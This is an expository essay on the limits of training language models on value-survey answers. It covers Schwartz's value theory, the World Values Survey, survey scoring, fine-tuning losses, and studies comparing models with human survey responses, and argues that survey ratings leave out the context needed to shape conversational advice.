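# Limits of Value Surveys as Training Data for Language Model Alignment

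## Value surveys and how they came to be used on language models

A value survey asks people what they consider important or right, using fixed questions and answer options. Psychologists and political scientists have used them for decades to compare individuals, generations and countries. From about 2022, computer scientists began putting the same questions to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some also trained models on people's answers, hoping the models would take on human values, or those of one nation. This work is part of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people want. Researchers in this area repeatedly use the questionnaires of Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and the World Values Survey (WVS), which political scientists run in waves across much of the world.

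### Schwartz's circle of values

*Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve people as guiding principles. Honesty is a value in this sense because it can matter at work, in sport or among friends, while an opinion about one particular tax is not. Schwartz distinguishes values by the motives behind them and derives ten motives from people's biological needs, the demands of living alongside others, and the survival of groups.

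He arranges the ten values in a circle. Universalism (concern for all people and for nature) is next to benevolence (concern for the people close to one). Tradition and conformity, which both put social expectations above the self, come next, followed by security, power (a wish for control and status) and achievement (a wish for success that people recognise). Hedonism (pleasure), stimulation (novelty) and self-direction (independent thought and action) lead back to universalism. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together. A person who works for her own success usually strengthens her social position too, so achievement is next to power. Values on opposite sides conflict, as when the same ambition leaves her little time for people who need help.

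If the circular arrangement is right, a trait that goes with one value should go somewhat less with the neighbouring values, and least with those across the circle. Schwartz (2023) tested this on the ages of 5,867 Italians in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, written for the planners of the European Social Survey, a poll of European populations. Older people gave more weight to tradition (a correlation of 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none) and a little more to universalism (0.13). The correlation with age was negative for self-direction (−0.16) and most negative for hedonism (−0.35), then rose through achievement (−0.24) and power (−0.07) to security (0.24). These correlations are modest, but they rise and fall around the circle much as the theory predicts.

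The circle is a continuum, so researchers can divide it into narrower values. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) lists nineteen that people reliably tell apart. Benevolence, for instance, is split into being dependable and being caring, and two new values, humility and "face" (keeping up one's public image), lie on the borders between older groups. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found the same nineteen values in the answers of 9,590 people in China.

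### The two questionnaires and their scores

The older instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), is a list of 57 abstract terms such as "social justice", each with a short explanation. Respondents rate how important each term is as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). They first choose the most and least important terms, which anchor their other ratings. People with little schooling find this hard, which was one reason Schwartz built a second instrument.

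In the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), respondents read one or two sentences about an unnamed person. One portrait, in paraphrase, describes a woman who enjoys having new ideas and doing things her own way. Respondents rate how much she is like them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" (1) to "very much like me" (6). The portrait represents self-direction, though the word "value" never appears. Schwartz assumes that people who have never put their values into words can still recognise them in somebody else. His team simplified the language until eleven-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood it. The PVQ has versions with 21, 40 and 57 portraits, and the shortest has been part of the European Social Survey since 2002. Schwartz deliberately specified no setting in either the SVS or the PVQ because he wanted to measure the priorities that people carry from one situation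 to the next.

GESIS, a German institute for the social sciences, sets out how to turn the ratings into a value profile, meaning one person's scores on the whole set of values. The analyst averages the ratings that belong to each value, then subtracts the person's mean over all the items. (In the European data files the codes run backwards, with 1 for "very much like me", so the analyst has to reverse them first.) Suppose a toy questionnaire with two portraits for each of three values, and two invented respondents:

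| | Benevolence | Security | Power | Mean of all six ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's ratings | 6, 5 | 5, 5 | 3, 3 | 4.5 |
| Ana's averages | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 | |
| Ana's profile | +1.0 | +0.5 | −1.5 | |
| Ben's ratings | 4, 4 | 4, 3 | 2, 1 | 3.0 |
| Ben's averages | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | |
| Ben's profile | +1.0 | +0.5 | −1.5 | |

Ana rates everything higher than Ben does, yet the two have the same profile. Subtracting each person's average corrects for the fact that some people call nearly everything important while others keep to the middle of the scale. It also reflects Schwartz's view that behaviour follows from the trade-off between values and hardly at all from the level of any single one. The resulting profile is purely relative. Its three scores add up to zero, so nobody can score high on all of them. A single raw rating is therefore ambiguous. A 4 for a benevolence portrait belongs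 to Ben's top value, but the same rating from Ana would be below her average. This matters when someone extracts single ratings from the survey data and uses them as training examples.

One person's scores are also imprecise, because most values have only two portraits. Schwartz gives the 21-portrait version an average internal consistency of 0.57, on a measure that approaches 1 when answers to the items for a value rise and fall together. He accepts this low figure in exchange for a short survey, and attributes it partly to choosing items that cover different aspects of a value. The imprecision matters less when comparing large groups, because much of the random error averages out.

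### The World Values Survey

The WVS is broader and less tied to one theory. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, reports that the survey has gathered the views of over 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981. Each wave takes several years and draws new national samples. The seventh ran from 2017 to 2022, with late additions from India and Uzbekistan. The eighth began in January 2024 and is planned to end in 2026.

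IHSN, a catalogue of household surveys, reproduces the rules for an earlier wave, which call for samples drawn from all adult residents up to age 85, including non-citizens. The preferred method is a full probability sample, in which every resident has a known chance of selection, though according to the same rules the cost may be prohibitive. National samples are not large, and the seventh wave's target in South Korea was 1,200 adults, according to the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea*.

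Every participant in the seventh wave was asked 290 questions. Of these, 259 covered subjects such as happiness, trust, religion, migration, politics and the economy, and the rest covered the participant's own circumstances. The questions vary in form. For example, participants rate how important leisure is in their lives, from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important), or say how far they agree that men make better political leaders than women. *WORLDVALUESBENCH* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) describes the two files that the public receives, a table of numbers with one row per participant and one column per question, and a codebook that gives the wording behind each number. Negative codes mark a "don't know" or a missing answer.

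Many of these items are attitude questions, and Schwartz doubts that they reveal basic values. An attitude can rest on several values at once, and it shifts with events. Schwartz cites work by Clarke and colleagues on a four-item index that sorts people into "materialists", who put economic and physical security first, and "postmaterialists", who put self-expression first. When "creating more jobs" replaced "fighting rising prices" as an option, the size of each group changed substantially. High unemployment produced more materialists when the list included jobs, and high inflation produced more when it included prices. An analyst can learn a good deal from the WVS about what Jordanians or Germans thought of a subject in a given year, but has to infer their underlying priorities.

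Researchers designed both surveys to compare people and populations, not to instruct anyone how to behave. The European Social Survey (2023) lists measuring how values differ between people and countries, and how they change over time, among the main reasons it was founded. However, comparisons of country averages on the 21-portrait PVQ may not be meaningful, according to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*.

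### How a language model learns

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a text, it returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Developers start with random weights and train the model on an enormous body of writing. The model predicts the next word, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. After a very large number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text, including a questionnaire.

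Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually pairs of a prompt and a desired reply. In survey training, the prompt is a survey question and the reply is a survey answer. If the desired answer is "5" and the model gives it a probability of 0.10, the penalty is about 2.3 (using natural logarithms). It falls to about 0.7 once training has raised the probability to 0.50. If the examples come from many people who disagree, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the share of people who chose each option. The method can therefore, in principle, teach a response distribution, such as 60 per cent for one answer and 40 per cent for another. In either case, each example corrects the model on only a word or a digit, while a written reply of three hundred words would correct it on hundreds of choices about what to say next.

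Developers also use preference data. People read two or more complete replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and training then makes similar replies more likely. Some developers train directly on these judgements, and others first train a second model to predict them.

Changing all the weights of a large model is expensive, so many researchers keep them fixed and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. In a common type called LoRA ("low-rank adaptation"), the adapter multiplies two thin matrices and adds the product to a large matrix of the model's weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, have 65,536 in total, or 0.4 per cent as many. A small adapter can still change a model's behaviour widely because the added weights are used in processing every text.

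### Measuring, setting a target, training

Computer scientists turned to surveys partly because they had little other data to use. Zhao and colleagues complain of a lack of large-scale data on values across cultures. The World Values Survey was free, its answers were already in numbers, and researchers could easily turn them into many examples. From some 93,000 participants and 239 questions, Zhao and colleagues made more than 21 million examples, each pairing a person's circumstances and a question with that person's answer.

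To test models on the examples, they told a model where a participant lived and how much schooling the participant had, asked it to predict that person's answer, and compared the distribution of its predictions with that of the human answers. They measured the difference using the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the other. If half of a group answers at one end of a scale from 0 to 1 and half at the other, a model that always picks the middle is 0.5 away, even though its average is correct. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, came within 0.2 of the human distribution on 75 per cent of the 36 questions in the test. The test measured how well the model could predict other people's answers, but not how it would treat a user who asked for advice.

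Setting a target means deciding whose answers a model should match. The target might be a nation's response distribution or a single person's profile. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had twenty people chat with a bot for a month, then compared the AI's guesses at their answers on the 57-portrait PVQ with their own answers. The two agreed moderately at the level of whole values, though the AI overrated self-direction and underrated tradition. The study used each person's profile as a standard for comparison and did not train a model on survey answers. A developer could try to meet such a standard without such training, for example with written instructions.

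In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) went further and trained models on the survey answers themselves. They had GPT-4 reword 50 WVS questions many times, then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the resulting questions, using the typical answer from each of nine cultures as the target reply. The "English" model learned to answer "disagree" to the statement about men as political leaders, while the "Arabic" model learned to answer "strongly agree". They justify their choice of data with a theory from social psychology that people's attitudes and behaviour are consistent with each other.

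In that theory, which is about people, Schwartz would attribute both a person's high rating of helpfulness and the help she gives her neighbours to one motive that existed before the survey. Training on survey answers makes a model more likely to give particular answers, and whether its other behaviour changes depends on how the weights behind those answers affect that behaviour. Researchers call such a change transfer when it appears on tasks that do not look like the training examples. A conversation about a sick parent or a dishonest employer looks very little like a rating scale. Can training on survey answers teach a model how to act on values in such a conversation?

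## What a questionnaire answer records and what it leaves out

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on the survey answers of Ana, the invented respondent, to make it reply in keeping with her values. Ana rated benevolence one point above her own average, security half a point above it, and power a point and a half below it. A user writes to the chatbot: "My sister wants to borrow £4,000. I don't want to lend it to her. Help me tell her no."

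### Two replies, one profile

The chatbot could do as the user asks and offer her a message to send: "I love you, but I'm not going to lend you the money. I know that's hard to hear. I can come over on Sunday and go through the bills with you." It might add that a vague answer would only keep her sister hoping.

The model could also try to change her mind: "I'd find out what the money is for before saying no. If she is about to lose her flat, £4,000 now could save you both from something much worse. I'd offer her whatever you can afford to lose, and I can help you write that message instead."

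The first reply helps the user refuse and the second works against the refusal, yet each of them fits Ana's profile:

| Ana's profile | Helping the user refuse | Urging the user to lend |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence, high | The sister gets honesty and practical help, and the user avoids a loan she would resent | The sister gets money when she needs it |
| Security, above average | The user keeps her savings | The sister keeps her home |
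| Power, low | The user does not become her sister's creditor | The user does not put wealth before her family |

The full PVQ would add scores for seven more values, but they would not settle the matter. For instance, a high score for self-direction could be a reason to respect the user's decision or to help the sister stay independent.

### Importance without relevance

Schwartz's own account of how values lead to action explains the difficulty. Almost any action bears on several values at once. In his example, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, at some cost to hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. How much each value contributes to the decision depends on its importance to the person and on its relevance to the action. A simple formula (an illustration, not Schwartz's own) would be:

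score of an action = sum over all values of (importance of the value × relevance of the value to this action in this situation)

Ana's questionnaire gives benevolence an importance of 1.0 and security an importance of 0.5. This example omits power to keep the sum short. If the sister is behind with her rent, lending helps her, which counts +1 for benevolence, but it puts the user's savings at risk, which counts −1 for security. Lending then scores 1.0 − 0.5 = +0.5, and refusing, with the signs reversed, scores −0.5. If the sister gambles, the loan funds her gambling, so benevolence counts −1 as well. Lending then scores −1.5 and refusing +1.5. The better action changes from lending to refusing, although Ana's values stay the same.

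Schwartz deliberately left situations out, which makes sense in a survey. But someone who trains a chatbot on the answers has data only on how important each value is to a respondent, not on how relevant that value is in a given situation.

A questionnaire answer also leaves out the stakes and the sisters' history. The £4,000 may be a tenth of the user's savings or all of them, and there may be two earlier unpaid loans between the sisters. The user may also need the money for her children, but a single benevolence score covers both them and her sister, so it doesn't show this trade-off within one value. Nor does a rating show how to word the reply, which is much of what the user wants help with. For example, "I can't" would be easier to send than "I won't", but it may be untrue.

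The ratings also leave out Ana's reasons. Schwartz makes a similar complaint about the index of materialists and postmaterialists, in which people choose among goals for their country. He writes that someone who picks "protecting freedom of speech" is presumably tolerant and open-minded, but could also be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears government control. The analyst sees the same choice in either case.

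Ana's answer also leaves out how an adviser should treat a stranger who has already made up her mind, because Ana was describing what matters in her own life. No survey researcher would count this omission as a fault.

### A hundred bits, and whether they are the right ones

Information theory gives an upper limit on what Ana's answers can contain. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among six equally likely options carries log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. The 40-portrait version of the PVQ therefore holds at most

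40 × log₂ 6 ≈ 103 bits.

A computer that stores plain text at eight bits per character would need about as much for the words "ask my sister".

Real answers hold less information than six options allow, because people do not use the options equally. If 2, 5, 13, 25, 35 and 20 per cent of respondents chose the options from 1 to 6, each answer would carry about 2.2 bits and all 40 about 88. The total falls further because answers to portraits of the same value tend to rise and fall together. Some of what remains is chance, although the questionnaire does measure something fairly stable. Schwartz reports that when students in Israel repeated the PVQ after two weeks, their two sets of scores correlated at between 0.66 (self-direction) and 0.88 (security). In Germany, after six weeks, the correlations ranged from 0.62 (benevolence) to 0.82 (achievement).

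A hundred bits can be enough. Forty answers with six options allow about 10³¹ different sheets, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A single bit would be enough to choose between the two replies about the loan if it were the right one, such as Ana's answer to whether an adviser should argue with someone who has already decided. The survey's usefulness here depends on how much its answers reduce uncertainty about the reply. If people with Ana's profile split evenly between the two replies, knowing the profile would leave the full one bit of uncertainty about which reply such a person wanted. A 60 to 40 split would leave about 0.97 bits, and even an 80 to 20 split would leave 0.72.

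Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* that surveys measure too few values. They count nineteen dimensions in Schwartz's later theory and ten in the World Values Survey, and think so few will probably miss much of the variety of values in language models. They therefore collected 87 values from several theories and used language models to write thousands of questions about them. A longer list raises the limit on information, but a longer list of abstract values would still not help with the loan. One of their questions offers a choice between working overtime to finish a project and delegating tasks to protect one's free time. This is more promising because a person who answers it has weighed two goods against each other in a recognisable setting.

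### Predicting a person's answers from her other answers

*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) uses the World Values Survey to test how much a person's survey answers reveal about their other answers, rather than about their conduct. Its dataset, IndieValueCatalog, contains the answers of 93,279 people to 253 questions, rewritten as plain statements such as "I feel very secure these days", with about 242 statements per person. The questions allow 1.65 × 10¹³⁹ combinations of answers, or at most about 462 bits per person, over four times the limit for the 40-portrait PVQ.

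The researchers showed a model up to 200 statements from one person and asked it to pick that person's answers to 39 other questions, three from each of thirteen subject areas. They repeated this with three different sets of held-back questions and tested 800 people, none of whom appeared in the training data. The test had a coarse version, which merged answers leaning the same way, and a full version, which kept the finer gradations. On the coarse version, ten models from 2024 scored between about 55 and 65 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for random choice.

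Ignoring the individual and choosing the most common answer worldwide was right 65 per cent of the time, about as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the ten models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for several methods, including a Llama model that the researchers fine-tuned on the survey.

| Method | Coarse version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4 | 27.9 |
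| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 54.8 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4o, told only age, country and similar facts | 60.3 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o, shown 200 of the person's answers | 63.5 | 35.6 |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0 | 48.7 |
| Most common answer among the people who answered most similarly | 73.7 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, shown 200 answers, before training | 54.3 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, shown 200 answers, after training | 74.7 | 60.6 |

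Training raised the small Llama model's accuracy by 20 points on the coarse version, well above that of the larger GPT-4o. Some of that gain must come from learning which answers are common. A fairer measure of what the model learned about individuals is its lead over always guessing the most common answer worldwide. That lead was about 10 points on the coarse version and 12 on the full one. The trained model still got a quarter of the coarse answers wrong after seeing 200 of the person's other answers. Stronger models than those of 2024 may do better without training. However, the trained model scored only about a point apart from a much simpler search for similar respondents, which suggests that the answers themselves are part of what limits accuracy.

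The gains from giving GPT-4o a person's other answers also depended heavily on the subject. Its accuracy rose from 37 to 73 per cent on religious questions, stayed at 58 per cent on economic questions, and fell slightly on happiness, from about 80 to 79 per cent. Knowing that a person does not believe in life after death helps a good deal in predicting her other religious answers, but apparently very little in predicting her views on incomes or private ownership. If answers on one survey topic do not help predict answers on another, a developer has no obvious reason to expect them to predict how someone would act in a quarrel about money.

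Jiang and colleagues also found that what a model learned from one form of a question did not always carry over to another. A model trained only on the coarse version scored 73.6 per cent on that version but 44.1 per cent on the full one, which is worse than always choosing the most common answer worldwide. It had learned to predict whether people feel secure or insecure, but not to tell "very secure" from "quite secure". A model trained on the full version did almost as well on the coarse version as the model trained only on that version.

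All of this concerns predicting people's questionnaire answers. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that static, abstract questions lack the complexity of real interactions. They add that applying someone's values to a system's behaviour is not simple, even with a good model of those values.

### How well values predict what people do

For decades, psychologists have studied how people's values relate to their behaviour, usually by asking them to complete a value survey and report how often they do various things. Bardi and Schwartz (2003) report three such studies in *Values and Behavior*. Tradition and stimulation were strongly related to the behaviours that express them. The relation was moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

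Ana's case depends on two values, benevolence and security. Bardi and Schwartz suspect that social norms partly hide the link between these values and behaviour. If nearly everyone feels obliged to help a friend move house, people who care little about benevolence will help as well, so a record of who helped will be weak evidence of who values helping. Similar norms apply to much of what people ask chatbots about, such as family duties, promises and manners at work.

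People's values do correlate with their larger choices. Schwartz found that, among Israeli students, 47 studying economics or business rated power 3.54 on average, while 36 studying humanities rated it 2.66. Politically liberal students rated universalism 4.33, while nationalists rated it 3.45. But a degree subject or political allegiance reflects many smaller decisions, and a chatbot's reply is more like one of those.

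In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) measured the values of 703 Polish people with the 57-portrait PVQ and asked how often in the past year each had done 209 everyday things, from washing dishes to buying shares. The researchers had not chosen these acts for their connection with values, and most of the correlations were weak. The clearest were between tradition and following religious programmes on radio or television (0.37), and between independence of thought and buying books (0.32). Caring about people close to one had its highest positive correlation, 0.12, with writing poetry. With so many acts and a sample of this size, chance alone could produce a correlation of about 0.1.

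Giving to charity had almost no correlation with either form of benevolence (−0.01 for both). Its correlation with the part of universalism that covers justice and protection for all people was only 0.05, even though charity usually goes to strangers and Schwartz places concern for strangers under universalism.

Values correlate more strongly with behavior when many acts are combined. For each value, Skimina and colleagues combined the ten acts most closely related to it, and the correlations then ranged from 0.25 to 0.45, with a mean of 0.32. These figures are somewhat inflated because the study used the same data to select the acts and to test them. Suppose that half of all people hold a value and half of all people often do some related thing. A correlation of 0.32 would then mean that 66 in every 100 people who hold the value do it often, compared with 34 in every 100 of the others. A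 value profile would thus help predict what a thousand people do in a year, but it would help much less in predicting what one of them will do on a particular day.

Their explanation separates value traits, meaning what matters to a person in general, from value states, meaning what matters to her at a given moment. Someone with a strong benevolence trait responds more quickly when a situation calls for benevolence, but she does not act benevolently all day. To study states, the researchers contacted 374 people seven times a day for a week and asked what they had been doing in the past fifteen minutes and how important each of nine values had been to them during that time. They collected reports on 9,416 acts. The method is laborious, but the researchers could not have learned which values were active on each occasion from a questionnaire about life in general.

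They also describe acts that some people perform because of one value and others because of its opposite. When an analyst pools everyone's answers, the opposing effects cancel out and the act seems unrelated to values. Refusing to lend a sister money may well be such an act, since one person refuses in order to stay rich and another because she thinks the money would harm her sister.

Later work reaches much the same overall conclusion. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, a systematic literature review, finds consistent evidence that values help to predict behaviour, but only when something activates them. Values often affect behaviour through attitudes, and circumstances can strengthen or weaken the link. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, note that the relations are usually weak to moderate. But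 in a large and varied sample, they found a stronger link between a value and self-reported behaviour among people who rated the value highly. A developer could therefore learn more from a respondent's top ratings than from her middling ones. Most of these studies also rely on self-reported behaviour, so part of the measured link may come from people describing themselves consistently.

### Can coarse answers teach behaviour that depends on context?

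The case against survey answers as training data now has enough evidence behind it to set out in steps:

1. A survey answer records how important someone finds a value, or what she thinks of an issue, apart from any particular conversation.
2. The right reply in a conversation depends on its particulars, so the same survey answers are compatible with opposite replies.
3. A training example teaches a model only what separates the desired answer in that example from the alternatives.
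4. Training on survey answers therefore cannot teach a model which of the opposite replies to give.

The first premise is true of Schwartz's portraits by design, but less so of the World Values Survey, where many questions name an issue, such as immigration or women in politics. A model that learns a population's answers on immigration has learned something relevant to conversations about immigration, even if the answers don't show how to talk to an anxious immigrant.

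The second premise holds for the loan, and the weak results for benevolence suggest that the loan is not an exception. But the premise does not hold everywhere. Someone who puts tradition first is noticeably more likely to pray, so her profile would help a chatbot narrow the options when planning her Sunday.

The third premise is the doubtful one. Training on the answer "5" changes weights that the model also uses to write letters and give advice, so the advice may change too. The premise correctly describes what the examples specify, but it may be wrong about what training on them does. With that correction, the argument shows that the survey data do not determine the chatbot's reply about the loan, but not that the reply will stay the same after training.

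A defender of survey training can build on this point by arguing that a language model has already learned from novels, letters, advice columns and court reports how generous, cautious and ambitious people behave, including how they treat relatives who want money. Training on the survey then only has to select the kind of conduct that fits Ana's answers from the many kinds the model can already produce. On this view a hundred bits is enough, just as a short catalogue number is enough to find a long book.

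The results of Jiang and colleagues give some support for this. Averaged over both versions of their test, the trained model scored 67.7 per cent. The search for similar respondents scored 62.4 per cent when it was limited to 1,600 people, although the model was also trained on only 1,600 examples for each question. The difference presumably came from associations between opinions that the model had learned before this training. This is an example of selection, but only within the survey. Experiments that train a model on ratings and then give it other tasks could test whether ratings can also select conduct.

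Suppose training on Ana's ratings makes the chatbot reliably behave like a benevolent and fairly cautious person. It must still either help the user refuse the loan or argue with her, and Ana's ratings are consistent with both. The choice will depend on how the model came to associate benevolence with lending during its earlier training, perhaps from sentimental fiction or an online forum about difficult relatives. Two models with different earlier training could match Ana's ratings perfectly and still give opposite advice, and we could not tell from her questionnaire which advice reflected her values.

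The risk of misreading an answer is greater when the respondents belong to a group that the model knows less well. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* cites evidence that people in different societies can express the same value through different behaviour. People in Turkey, for example, attach as much importance to equality as people in other countries, but less to equality between men and women. If a developer trained a model on Turkish ratings of equality alone, the model might fill in what equality means from the mostly English-language text it learned from earlier. It would still score very well on the survey, but the developer would be attributing to Turkish respondents a view that many of them do not hold.

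A model trained on value surveys is hard to audit, that is, to check why it behaves as it does and on whose authority. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, include auditability among their criteria for an alignment target, the body of data or principles to which developers try to make a model conform. They argue that people should be able to inspect and interpret the target, and that it should be fine-grained enough to give real guidance. They doubt that abstract words such as "justice" or "family" can do this. A profile of respondents' values is easy to inspect, but nobody can inspect the step from the profile to the model's advice, because the respondents never took that step and the model's version of it is spread over billions of weights.

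The objection has limits, because every kind of training data leaves something for the model to fill in. A developer who only wants a chatbot to sound a little more cautious may not mind where the details come from. Their source matters more when the developer claims to represent someone. In that case, the developer can give the trained chatbot the loan request, show Ana the reply and ask whether she agrees with it. Her judgement would supply what her ratings left out, and the developer could have used it as training data from the start.

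## Training on survey ratings and what it changes

The developer has to train the chatbot on Ana's ratings before anyone can show her a reply from the trained version. Following one survey question through the training shows what it corrects and what it leaves unchanged.

### From a survey question to a loss

The developer first turns the question into a prompt that ends where the answer should go. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) does this with items from the European Social Survey. The prompt lists a respondent's country, gender, age band, education and the type of area they live in. It then explains a scale from 1 ("very much like me") to 6 ("not like me at all"), gives the official wording of an item without naming the value it measures, and ends with the word "Answer". A program then reads the model's probabilities for the listed options and ignores anything else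 the model might have written, such as a refusal.

Next the developer chooses a target. It can be as small as one digit. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) describes fine-tuning on two American surveys in which the target is the answer a respondent gave, without any reasoning. The loss for one such answer is the usual penalty, applied to the probability the model gives to that rating:

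loss = −log p(rating | question)

If the target is a whole group, the developer can compare two response distributions, h for the humans and m for the model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(h ‖ m) = sum over all options of h(option) × log [h(option) / m(option)]

The result is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose a question has three options, and the model is too sure of the first:

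| Option | People | Model | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.235 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) = +0.330 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = +0.139 |
| Sum | | | about 0.23 |

The KL divergence of 0.23 is measured in nats, which use natural logarithms where bits use base 2, and equals about 0.34 bits. If the developer trained on the same people one at a time, the average penalty would be 1.26 nats. Of this, 1.03 comes from disagreement among the people, which no model can remove, and the other 0.23 is the KL divergence. Both methods therefore lead towards the same model, which gives A half the probability.

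In a third method, Li and colleagues trained separate models for nine cultures, using only each culture's typical answer as the target. In this example that answer is A, so training would push the model's probability for A from 0.8 towards 1, further from the actual population's 0.5.

The order of the two distributions in the formula also changes the result. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) puts the model's distribution first, which gives 0.20 for the example above. If the model gave option C a probability of only 0.001, that option would add 1.06 to the divergence with the human distribution first and almost nothing with the model's first. Putting the human distribution first is therefore the stricter choice for a developer who wants to keep minority answers.

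### A perfect survey score with unchanged conversation

All these losses depend only on the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options after a survey prompt. A model could match the human distribution on every survey question, giving a KL divergence of zero, and otherwise write exactly what the original model would have written, including the same reply about the £4,000 loan. The loss would be just as low if the model's replies had become much less favourable to lending.

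Real training is unlikely to separate surveys from conversation so cleanly, because the model uses the same weights for both.

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model with one billion parameters on OpinionQA, a set of about 1,500 questions from American opinion polls. On questions held back from training, the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and people's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Jo also asked the model eight open-ended questions, including ones about the death penalty and universal healthcare, and generated a hundred replies to each question before training and a hundred after. Jo saw no discernible difference between the replies from before and after training.

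The training did make the model less accurate on almost all of the fifteen subjects that Jo plotted from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Jo suspects that training on the letters of answer options confused the model about such letters in other tasks. If so, the side effects depended on the format of the training examples rather than their subject. Although the model was trained on political opinions, it still discussed healthcare as before.

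For comparison, Jo trained the same model on short written answers from the game show *Family Feud*. This time the free text changed. The model cut off about a third of its stories and often told the first line of a joke without the punchline. This suggests that the form of the training target matters a great deal, but Jo tested only one very small model and judged the replies by reading them, which could easily miss a slight shift in opinion.

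### Predicting how groups will answer

Survey training works well when the aim is to predict surveys. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built the SubPOP dataset from the American Trends Panel, a series of polls by the Pew Research Center. Its training set has 3,229 questions, each with the response distributions of 22 groups of Americans, such as Republicans or people living in the South. They trained adapters on these distributions, using the KL divergence with the human distribution as the first argument, and tested four models on held-out polls and on the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

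The table gives the average Wasserstein distance for two of the models. To estimate a lower limit, Suh and colleagues repeatedly resampled the human respondents and measured how far each sample's results were from the original results.

| | OpinionQA polls | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-2-7B, told only the group | 0.173 | 0.206 |
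| Llama-2-7B after survey training | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama-3-70B, told only the group | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B after survey training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| New samples of the same people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Without training, the smaller model did hardly better than assigning equal probability to every answer, but with training it outperformed a model ten times its size. Suh and colleagues report that training reduced the gap between model and human results on OpinionQA by 32 to 46 per cent compared with the best alternative, though their published averages give 32 to 40 per cent. Even the best trained model remained about three times as far from the human results as a new sample of people would be.

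The training also improved predictions for groups the model had not seen. SubPOP has no data on age groups, yet the distance for Americans over 65 fell from 0.195 to 0.115. To check whether the model had learned only how Americans in general answer polls, Suh and colleagues named one level of education in the prompt and compared the predictions with the answers of people at other levels. The trained model's predictions fitted neighbouring levels better than distant ones, as real answers do, while the untrained model showed no such pattern. More data improves the predictions only slowly. A quarter of SubPOP gave 72 to 78 per cent of the total improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would reduce the distance for one of their models to 0.07.

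Jo similarly found that training on polls about one subject, such as religion or the environment, improved predictions on nearly all the others. Some of the largest improvements were between related subjects, for instance from politics to trust in institutions.

Language models also tend to give less varied answers than people do. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure this by the probability that two independent answers to a question are the same. In the three-option example, this probability is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 for people and 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66 for the model, so the model's answers match 1.7 times as often. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence. Here the gap is 0.28 and the limit is 0.48. As training brings the divergence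 towards zero, the gap must also approach zero.

The tests covered four small models from Google and Alibaba and used the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and part of the World Values Survey. Before training, answers from three of the models coincided 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's answers did. After training on about 3,000 examples, every model was typically within 10 per cent of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level. The fourth model started close to that level, but early training raised its rate to 2.2 times the human one on the General Social Survey before it came back down.

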